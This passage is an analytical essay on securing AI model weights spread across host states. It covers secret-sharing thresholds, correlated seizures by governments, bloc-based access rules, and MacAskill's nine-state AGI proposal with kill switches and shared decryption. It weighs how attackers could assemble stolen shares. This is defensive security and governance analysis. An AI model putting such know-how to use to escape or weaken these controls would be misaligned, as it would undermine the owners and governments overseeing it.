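Long and colleagues tested the method on two language models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text practically as well as before. With a change every 30 seconds, the larger model responded about 3 per cent more slowly and used about 10 per cent more graphics memory. For comparison, Long and colleagues cite 6 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on Petals, an earlier system that divides models by layer without protecting them. Secret-shared inference takes minutes per token on models a tenth that size.

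They also tried to repair a model assembled from blocks taken at different times. At first it performed about as badly as one with random weights. Retraining it to a set standard took at least 60 per cent of the computing power needed to reach that standard from scratch. This is a substantial obstacle but falls short of the goal set in 2024, that extraction should cost more than training.

#### What the method assumes

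The calculations assume an attacker who controls a small fraction of a large pool of machines and receives blocks at random. To get a model that fits together, the attacker needs every block within three consecutive periods, or about 90 seconds in the test setting. The paper approximates the chance of this as

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where T is the number of periods, p the attacker's fraction of the machines, R the number of copies of each block and S the number of blocks. With p = 1 per cent, R = 3 and S = 10, the chance over a year of 30-second periods is about 1 in 27,000.

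Host states do not fit these assumptions well. A state controls every machine on its territory, knows which block each one holds, and can keep that machine for years. If five states each host one block and agree to copy them in the same minute, they get the whole model. Four of them would have most of the weights in working order and would need to train only the missing block. Long and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack, but the 60 per cent figure does not measure how hard it would be. Under a Shamir scheme with t = 4, the same four states would learn nothing from their shares.

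The method also makes lost blocks harder to restore. An hour-old backup of a block no longer matches the neighbouring blocks, and if all the participants kept old versions, an attacker could collect a matching set. Each block therefore needs at least one live copy elsewhere, preferably in another state, but every extra copy gives governments another chance to seize it.

Long and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single machine that simulated the network, and they assume that most participants are honest. They also warn that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which might help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. For an owner mainly worried about a single seizure, the method runs at a usable speed and makes a captured block go out of date quickly, but it offers much less protection against several governments acting together.

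## Choosing a threshold when several states may fail together

The owner of a split model has to choose its thresholds before knowing which governments will turn against it. If recovering the stored weights takes k of n shares, the owner can lose n − k hosts and still restore the model, and an outsider can capture k − 1 shares without learning anything about the weights. These two numbers add up to n − 1. With five hosts, k = 3 tolerates two losses and two captures, while k = 4 tolerates one loss and three captures. An owner who wants more tolerance of one kind has to give up some of the other or add a host.

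Chaitanya, Vijayakumar and colleagues give the same rule for digital archives in *Middleware for a Re-configurable Distributed Archival Store Based on Secret Sharing*, and consider a k close to n desirable. That choice favours confidentiality, which makes sense for files that people seldom open, but a model that customers query every minute needs to tolerate the loss of more servers.

### The PASIS project

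Jay Wylie and colleagues studied this choice in PASIS, a Carnegie Mellon University project on storage systems that survive break-ins at some of their servers. In *Selecting the right data distribution scheme for a survivable storage system* (2001), they compared the performance, availability and security of different ways of encoding data, each with particular settings. They also examined how much the results depended on the system's characteristics, its workload and the levels of security and availability that its users wanted. They concluded that no choice is right for all systems.

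According to Tian, Yin and colleagues in *Secure Fragment Allocation in a Distributed Storage System with Heterogeneous Vulnerabilities*, PASIS combined secret sharing with information dispersal. Information dispersal produces smaller fragments, but someone with too few to restore the data may still learn part of it. If any three of five hosts can restore a model of 7 billion weights, each Shamir share takes up 56 gigabytes at 8 bytes per number, while a dispersed fragment takes up about 19 gigabytes. Subbiah and Blough, in *An Approach for Fault Tolerant and Secure Data Storage in Collaborative Work Environments*, chose full secret sharing despite its size, partly because they knew of no way to refresh dispersed fragments.

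### An example with five hosts

Suppose each of five hosts has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out during a year and, separately, a 5 per cent chance of having its share captured by one particular adversary. These rates are invented, since nobody has run such a service long enough to measure them. Assume that the hosts fail independently and that the owner replaces none of them during the year. Availability is then the chance that at least k hosts stay online all year.

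For k = 5, all five must stay, which has a probability of 0.9⁵ = 59.0 per cent. For k = 4, the owner can also lose any one of the five:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.590 + 0.328 = 0.919

The chance of theft follows in the same way. For k = 3, it is the chance that the adversary captures three, four or five shares:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012

| Shares needed to recover the weights (k) | Availability of the stored weights | Chance that the adversary captures at least k shares |
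|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold k from 5 to 4 adds 33 percentage points of availability with almost no loss of secrecy, but lowering it from 3 to 2 adds less than one point and makes theft about twenty times as likely. Given these figures, most owners would choose 3 or 4 for a stored backup.

The availability column applies to stored weights, not to a running model. With k = 3, the privacy threshold is t = 2, and plain inference needs all five hosts because multiplying two secrets takes 2t + 1 hosts. The service therefore has a 59.0 per cent chance of running all year without interruption, although the stored weights have a 99.1 per cent chance of remaining recoverable. Stored triples would raise the figure for inference to 99.1 per cent, but only until they ran out.

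The theft figures cover one year. If the hosts never refreshed their shares, the adversary could accumulate them, and the chance of it capturing three within five years would be 8.0 per cent. If the hosts refreshed them every year, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent, provided that the adversary could not stay inside a server after a refresh.

### When one event captures several shares

Several hosts can fail together, but the example treats each capture as independent. The strikes of March 2026, for instance, disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE. Joint captures can also happen without violence. Three allied governments might agree to pool what their agencies hold, or an adversary might find the same flaw in the software of three hosts.

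Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that one event gives the adversary three particular shares. For k = 3, the adversary fails only if this event does not happen and the separate captures also fall short:

1 − 0.98 × 0.9988 = 0.021

For k = 3, the risk rises from 0.12 to 2.1 per cent, almost all of it from the joint event. For k = 4, the adversary still needs one of the other two shares after the joint event, so the risk is 0.20 per cent, up from 0.003. For k = 5, it is 0.005 per cent. A higher k still lowers the risk, but ignoring the joint event would understate it by a factor of 18 for k = 3 and more than 60 for k = 4.

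If the event also stops the three servers, availability for k = 3 falls from 99.1 to 97.2 per cent, because the two remaining hosts cannot restore the weights.

#### What storage researchers found about joint failures

*Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems* (Nath, Yu and colleagues, 2006) tested storage schemes against failure records from three networks. The largest was PlanetLab, a worldwide research network with 277 machines on average. Four times in the first half of 2004, more than 35 of its machines went down within a few minutes.

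One study compared a scheme that needs 8 of 16 fragments with one that needs any one of four complete copies. Data in the 16-fragment scheme were unavailable about thirty times less often when machines failed independently, but about a hundred times more often with the recorded joint failures.

A larger group of machines can be more likely to fail than a smaller one when an event stops much of the network. If 60 per cent of all machines in a large network stop, four chosen at random have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one that works, but sixteen have only a 28 per cent chance of including at least eight. A larger group is safer against scattered failures because the share of machines it loses stays closer to the average. This does not help when the average loss is more than the group can tolerate, which here is half.

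The winning scheme stores four copies of the whole model, so an owner who needs to keep the model secret cannot simply adopt it. A low k protects best against losing several servers at once, while a high k protects best against having several captured at once.

Nath and colleagues also found that adding fragments soon brought little further benefit, even when the number doubled or tripled, because joint failures came in many sizes. Designs that assumed a single size either used 2.4 times the necessary resources or missed the availability target by a factor of about a hundred. The example above also assumes a single size, since its event captures exactly three hosts. If there were also a 0.5 per cent chance of an event that captured all five, the risk of theft would be at least 0.5 per cent for any k.

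The failures in these records had causes such as software bugs, overloaded machines and hacking, so the records don't show how often governments act together. Haeberlen, Mislove and Druschel write in *Glacier* that it is difficult to build an accurate failure model even for large computer networks. An owner should treat the 2 per cent in the example as a guess and check whether its preferred threshold would still be acceptable at 0.5 or 5 per cent.

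### Adding states from the same bloc

A bloc here means a group of states that might act together or that one adversary could control at the same time. Either the members of a military alliance or states that depend on the same neighbour or cloud company may form a bloc.

Suppose the owner expands from five hosts to seven and raises k from 3 to 4. If all hosts fail independently, availability of the stored weights rises from 99.1 to 99.7 per cent, and the chance of theft falls from 0.12 to 0.019 per cent. If the 2 per cent joint event is included, the result depends on where the new hosts are.

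| Arrangement | Shares the joint event captures | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2.1% |
| 4 of 7, both new hosts in the bloc | 5 | 2.0% |
| 4 of 7, both new hosts outside the bloc | 3 | 0.39% |

In the middle row, the owner pays for two more servers and gains almost nothing, because an event that affects the whole bloc now gives the adversary five shares, one more than it needs.

Tian and colleagues describe the same mistake with servers. In their example, 16 servers belong to four types, and servers of the same type share a weakness. An attacker who wants three fragments has to succeed three times if the fragments are on three types of server, but only once if they are all on the same type. Tian and colleagues therefore spread the fragments over as many types as possible.

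Nath and colleagues found that choosing machines based on which ones had failed together before helped very little, because the largest failures were the hardest to predict. An owner who looked only at past seizures would probably have the same difficulty. But alliances and shared suppliers are usually public knowledge before a crisis, so the owner can at least avoid grouping states with obvious ties.

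### Governments that do not pool their shares

The examples assume that all captured shares end up with one adversary. If three host states independently seize the servers on their territory, each government holds one share and none has the model. With k = 3, the chance of at least three such seizures is still 0.12 per cent, but if the governments then have a one-in-five chance of cooperating, the chance of theft is about 0.02 per cent.

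Rival governments have good reasons not to pool the shares they have seized. Each would be giving the others a model it wanted for itself, and might have to admit to a secret seizure before knowing whether the others had shares to offer. Any of them could also cheat by sending a false share in return for real ones.

Governments that seize shares do not have to trust one another completely to use them. Three governments with enough shares between them could run the model jointly by secret-shared inference, as the owner did, without any of them obtaining the weights. They could also wait, because a captured share remains useful as long as other shares of the same generation exist, and governments that are rivals this year may be allies in five years. The owner can count on separately seized shares not being used together only if the remaining hosts refresh their own shares promptly.

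### Rules that name permitted combinations

A threshold treats all hosts alike, even if the owner knows that some are more likely to cooperate. An access structure instead specifies which combinations of hosts can recover the secret from their shares. In the schemes Subbiah and Blough describe, the shares held by any other combination reveal nothing about the secret.

Suppose six hosts belong to two blocs, East and West, with three in each, and the owner wants recovery to require two hosts from each bloc. It can split the weight twice. For the weight 7, it first makes two additive pieces modulo 11, for example 4 for East and 3 for West. It then divides each piece among the three hosts of that bloc with a random line:

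| | Line | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East (piece 4) | 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| West (piece 3) | 3 + 5x | 8 | 2 | 7 |

Any two East hosts can recover East's piece, which is 4, and any two West hosts can recover West's piece, which is 3. All three East hosts together still learn only the 4. As far as they can tell, West's piece could be any number from 0 to 10, and so could the weight.

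Mitsuru Ito, Akira Saito and Takao Nishizeki found a method that works for any such rule, and Subbiah and Blough explain it for simple thresholds. Like replicated sharing, it uses one additive piece for each of the largest groups that must not recover the secret. The East–West rule requires six pieces, two for each host, so this method takes twice the storage of the two-step method.

#### How the bloc rule compares with a threshold

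A rule that accepts any four of the six hosts also stops three East hosts from recovering the weights on their own. However, they would need only one West host to help them, compared with two under the bloc rule. The table uses the same rates as before and adds a 2 per cent chance that one event captures all of East.

| Rule for six hosts | Availability of the stored weights | Theft by separate captures | Theft with the joint event |
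|---|---|---|---|
| Any four | 98.4% | 0.009% | 0.29% |
| Two from each bloc | 94.5% | 0.005% | 0.020% |

The bloc rule makes theft about fifteen times less likely when a joint event is possible, but it lowers availability by four percentage points. The four-host threshold allows recovery after any two losses, whereas under the bloc rule two losses in the same bloc prevent it.

Requiring hosts from each bloc is more useful when the blocs are unequal. With five hosts in East and three in West, a simple threshold must be at least six to stop East from recovering the weights alone, so the owner can lose at most two hosts. If the rule instead requires two hosts from each bloc, the owner can lose three hosts in East and one in West and still recover the weights, although losing two in West would prevent recovery.

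#### Why each bloc gets a veto

With only two blocs, any rule that stops each bloc from recovering the weights alone also lets each bloc prevent recovery by withdrawing. If West withdraws, only East's hosts are left, and they cannot recover the weights on their own.

If there is a third bloc, the owner can split the weights among the three so that any two pieces are enough to recover the model, and then split each bloc's piece among its members. No bloc can then recover the model alone or prevent the other two from recovering it. But any two blocs can steal the model by cooperating, so the owner has to find three blocs of which no two are likely to do so.

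These rules are easier to use for storage than for inference. Under the two-bloc rule, East and West are forbidden coalitions that together include every host, so the plain protocol cannot multiply secrets, which inference requires. The hosts need prepared triples or encryption instead. With three blocs of three hosts and a threshold of two within each bloc, plain inference is possible but needs all nine hosts.

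### MacAskill's proposal for nine founding states

The philosopher William MacAskill included a split of this kind in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which the research organisation Forethought published on 26 January 2026. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

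The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and MacAskill chose the other four for their role in making advanced chips. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for them. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to the founding members, and two-thirds of the members would have to agree to decrypt them.

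He presents all this tentatively, expects many specifics to be wrong and does not plan to develop the idea further. The footnoted version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, names Shamir's scheme as one possible method.

#### Who could open the weights and who could block

Two-thirds of nine is six, so any six members could decrypt the weights and any four could block decryption by withholding their parts. Here k = 6 and t = 5. The project could lose three members and still decrypt, and the weights would stay secret even if one adversary captured five parts.

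The United States alone could do neither. MacAskill intends this, because he wants to prevent it from taking over the data centres once they contain AGI. But the division gives the United States much less power over decryption than over votes. It would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, and no major decision could reach the required two-thirds without it. Yet six of the other eight members could combine their parts and decrypt the weights against its wishes, if they had a copy of the encrypted file and machines to run the model. MacAskill does not discuss this possibility, and an American government might object to it.

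With a threshold of six of the nine members, the Five Eyes would need only one of the four chip states to join them. Each group would also have a veto, much as under the East–West rule, because only five members would be left if the chip states withheld their parts, and only four if the Five Eyes did.

At the same invented rates as before, the chance that one adversary captures six of the nine parts separately is about 0.0001 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one event gives it all five parts held by the Five Eyes, the risk rises to about 0.37 per cent. Requiring at least two chip states among the six would reduce this risk, but any three of the four chip states could then block decryption.

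#### What happens after decryption

Splitting the weights, like splitting a decryption key, protects the model in storage but not while it runs. Suppose six members agree to decrypt it for a data centre in Texas. If the US government later takes over the building, the other members can refuse further cooperation, but the machines already contain the weights and can keep running the model until they restart. American officials could also copy the weights and load them elsewhere.

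The kill switches are meant to deal with this danger. They would have to work before officials disconnected them or copied the model, and stopping the original machines would not stop a copy already running elsewhere. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding member owns a fraction of the processors and can destroy its own. A member with 5 per cent of the processors could reduce the project's capacity by 5 per cent but could not stop the model.

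Secret-shared inference would also protect the weights during use, but with t = 5 the plain protocol needs eleven hosts, and the project would have only nine. Nine hosts could run it with t = 4 if all of them stayed online, but any five could then recover the weights, so the Five Eyes could do so on their own. Current methods would also be far too slow for the largest models.

#### Details the proposal does not settle

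Several unclear details would change how much power each member has:

- MacAskill writes that the weights "are encrypted and parts are distributed". The parts might be pieces of the encrypted file or shares of the key. Shares of a key would be small enough to back up easily, while pieces of the file would take up far more space.
- The members might approve decryption once, for each new model or whenever a machine restarts. The last option would give them the most control, but a power failure in Texas could then require calls to six governments.
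- One leader might be able to stop every data centre, or several might have to act together. If each of nine leaders had a 10 per cent chance of using such a switch in a given year, the chance that nobody used it would be 39 per cent.
- A switch might cut the power, erase the weights or destroy the processors. The project could recover from a power cut within hours, but replacing the processors could take years.

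Frequent approvals would also conflict with the rest of the plan. In its summary of the series, Forethought says that other countries would influence only a few decisions, while the United States would run the project from day to day. Restarting a server is a daily decision in most data centres. For the plan to work as described, decryption probably has to be rare, reserved for events such as the approval of a new model. The threshold would then do little to control the model after it is decrypted.

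The plain-English draft treaty in the appendix leaves out both the encryption and the kill switches. It also requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, while the main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Governments that signed this draft unchanged would have no treaty right to a part of the weights or to a kill switch.

MacAskill sees the power to stop the project as an advantage because he wants its members to be able to slow AI development at dangerous moments. A company selling access to a model would see most of the same vetoes as defects.

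### Do more host states make the weights safer?

Adding host states may not make the weights safer from theft. An owner might expect it to, because a thief would have to break into more places, but this reasoning depends on several premises, and each can fail.

#### The thief needs more shares

Adding hosts without raising the threshold k makes theft more likely. If the owner expands from five hosts to seven but keeps k = 3, a thief still needs three shares but can take them from any of seven hosts. The chance of theft by separate captures rises from 0.12 to 0.38 per cent.

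A defender of the argument can reply that the owner should raise k as well. With k = 4, the chance falls to 0.019 per cent, and the stored weights also become more available. This answers the objection for storage, but plain inference with t = 3 would need all seven hosts, so its chance of an uninterrupted year would fall from 59.0 to 47.8 per cent.

#### The new states are as safe as the old ones

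An owner normally chooses the safest states first, so the sixth and seventh are likely to be riskier. If the five original hosts each have a 5 per cent chance of capture and the two new ones each have a 20 per cent chance, the risk for all seven with k = 4 is 0.13 per cent, slightly higher than the 0.12 per cent for the original five with k = 3. Adding the two hosts therefore does not improve secrecy.

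The danger of theft depends on who the thief is. A neutral country with poor physical security may be a better host than a well-guarded country that shares intelligence with the owner's main adversary. A burglar could also sell a stolen disk to that adversary, but the adversary would need to have the other shares already.

#### Captures happen separately

The seven-host example showed that adding two states helps little if one event can capture all the hosts in their bloc. Political distance between host states does not give complete protection either, because a hostile power could order spies in several unrelated states to copy disks in the same week.

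Stealing shares from several states is still harder than a single burglary. Each additional state has its own police, who may discover the spies, and a discovery in one state would warn the others to refresh their shares. Additional states help as long as capturing one share does not guarantee capturing the rest, and they help most when no single government or company can reach them all.

#### The shares are the easiest way to get the weights

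Suppose the owner keeps a master copy at home and a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing it each year. If three of five shares are needed to reconstruct the weights, the total annual risk of theft is about 1.1 per cent. Requiring four of seven reduces it only to about 1.0 per cent. Better security for the master copy would therefore reduce the risk more than adding two host states.

Subbiah and Blough similarly object that an attacker may find the key to encrypted storage through weaknesses elsewhere, such as in clients' applications. In *Survivable storage systems* (2001), the PASIS researchers used threshold schemes to guard against compromised servers and had the servers record every access as a guard against compromised clients.

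Splitting the model is meant to let its owner use computers abroad without giving any one foreign government the whole model, and it does so even if the copy at the owner's headquarters remains vulnerable. But once that copy is the weakest point, adding more host states does not make the weights noticeably safer.

### Fear of theft and fear of interruption

The table compares four arrangements under the same invented rates. The last column adds a 2 per cent chance that one event captures three of the original five shares, assuming that the event cannot affect the sixth or seventh host.

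| Hosts | Privacy threshold | Stored weights stay recoverable | Plain inference is never interrupted | Theft by separate captures | Theft with the joint event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.1% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.1% | 59.0% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 7 | 2 | 99.98% | 97.4% | 0.38% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 99.7% | 47.8% | 0.019% | 0.39% |

An owner who fears theft most would choose seven hosts with t = 3 and place the additional two outside any bloc the others belong to. The owner would accept that any one state can interrupt plain inference, and would keep a stock of triples so that four hosts can continue for a while. A developer whose rivals would pay billions for the model might choose this because nobody can take back stolen weights, while an interruption ends once a substitute host is running.

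An owner that fears interruption most, such as a hospital network that uses a modest model for urgent cases, would do better with seven hosts and t = 2. It could lose any two hosts and continue without prepared material. If it can afford only five hosts, t = 1 is almost as reliable, but theft through separate captures is about six times as likely.

Owners with less extreme fears can weigh the harm of a theft against the harm of an interruption. With five hosts, lowering t from 2 to 1 reduces the chance of an interruption by 40 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 2.1 points. The change is worthwhile if a theft would be less than about 19 times as bad as an interruption. The joint event hardly alters this ratio, because three captured shares are enough to recover the model under both thresholds.

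One owner may also need different thresholds for different models. *A protocol family approach to survivable storage infrastructures* (Wylie, Goodson and colleagues) describes a storage system in which the same servers can protect each data item against different kinds and numbers of faults. Similarly, seven hosts could hold a developer's newest model with t = 3 and last year's model, which would be less valuable to a thief, with t = 2.

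The right threshold may change after the owner has distributed the shares. Chaitanya and colleagues list several reasons, including compromised servers, new members and regulations that make the data more sensitive. The owner can change the threshold by redistributing the shares, but lowering it is safer than raising it, because an increase adds no protection if the old hosts keep their old shares. An owner who is unsure should therefore start with the higher threshold and lower it later if interruptions prove to be the greater problem.
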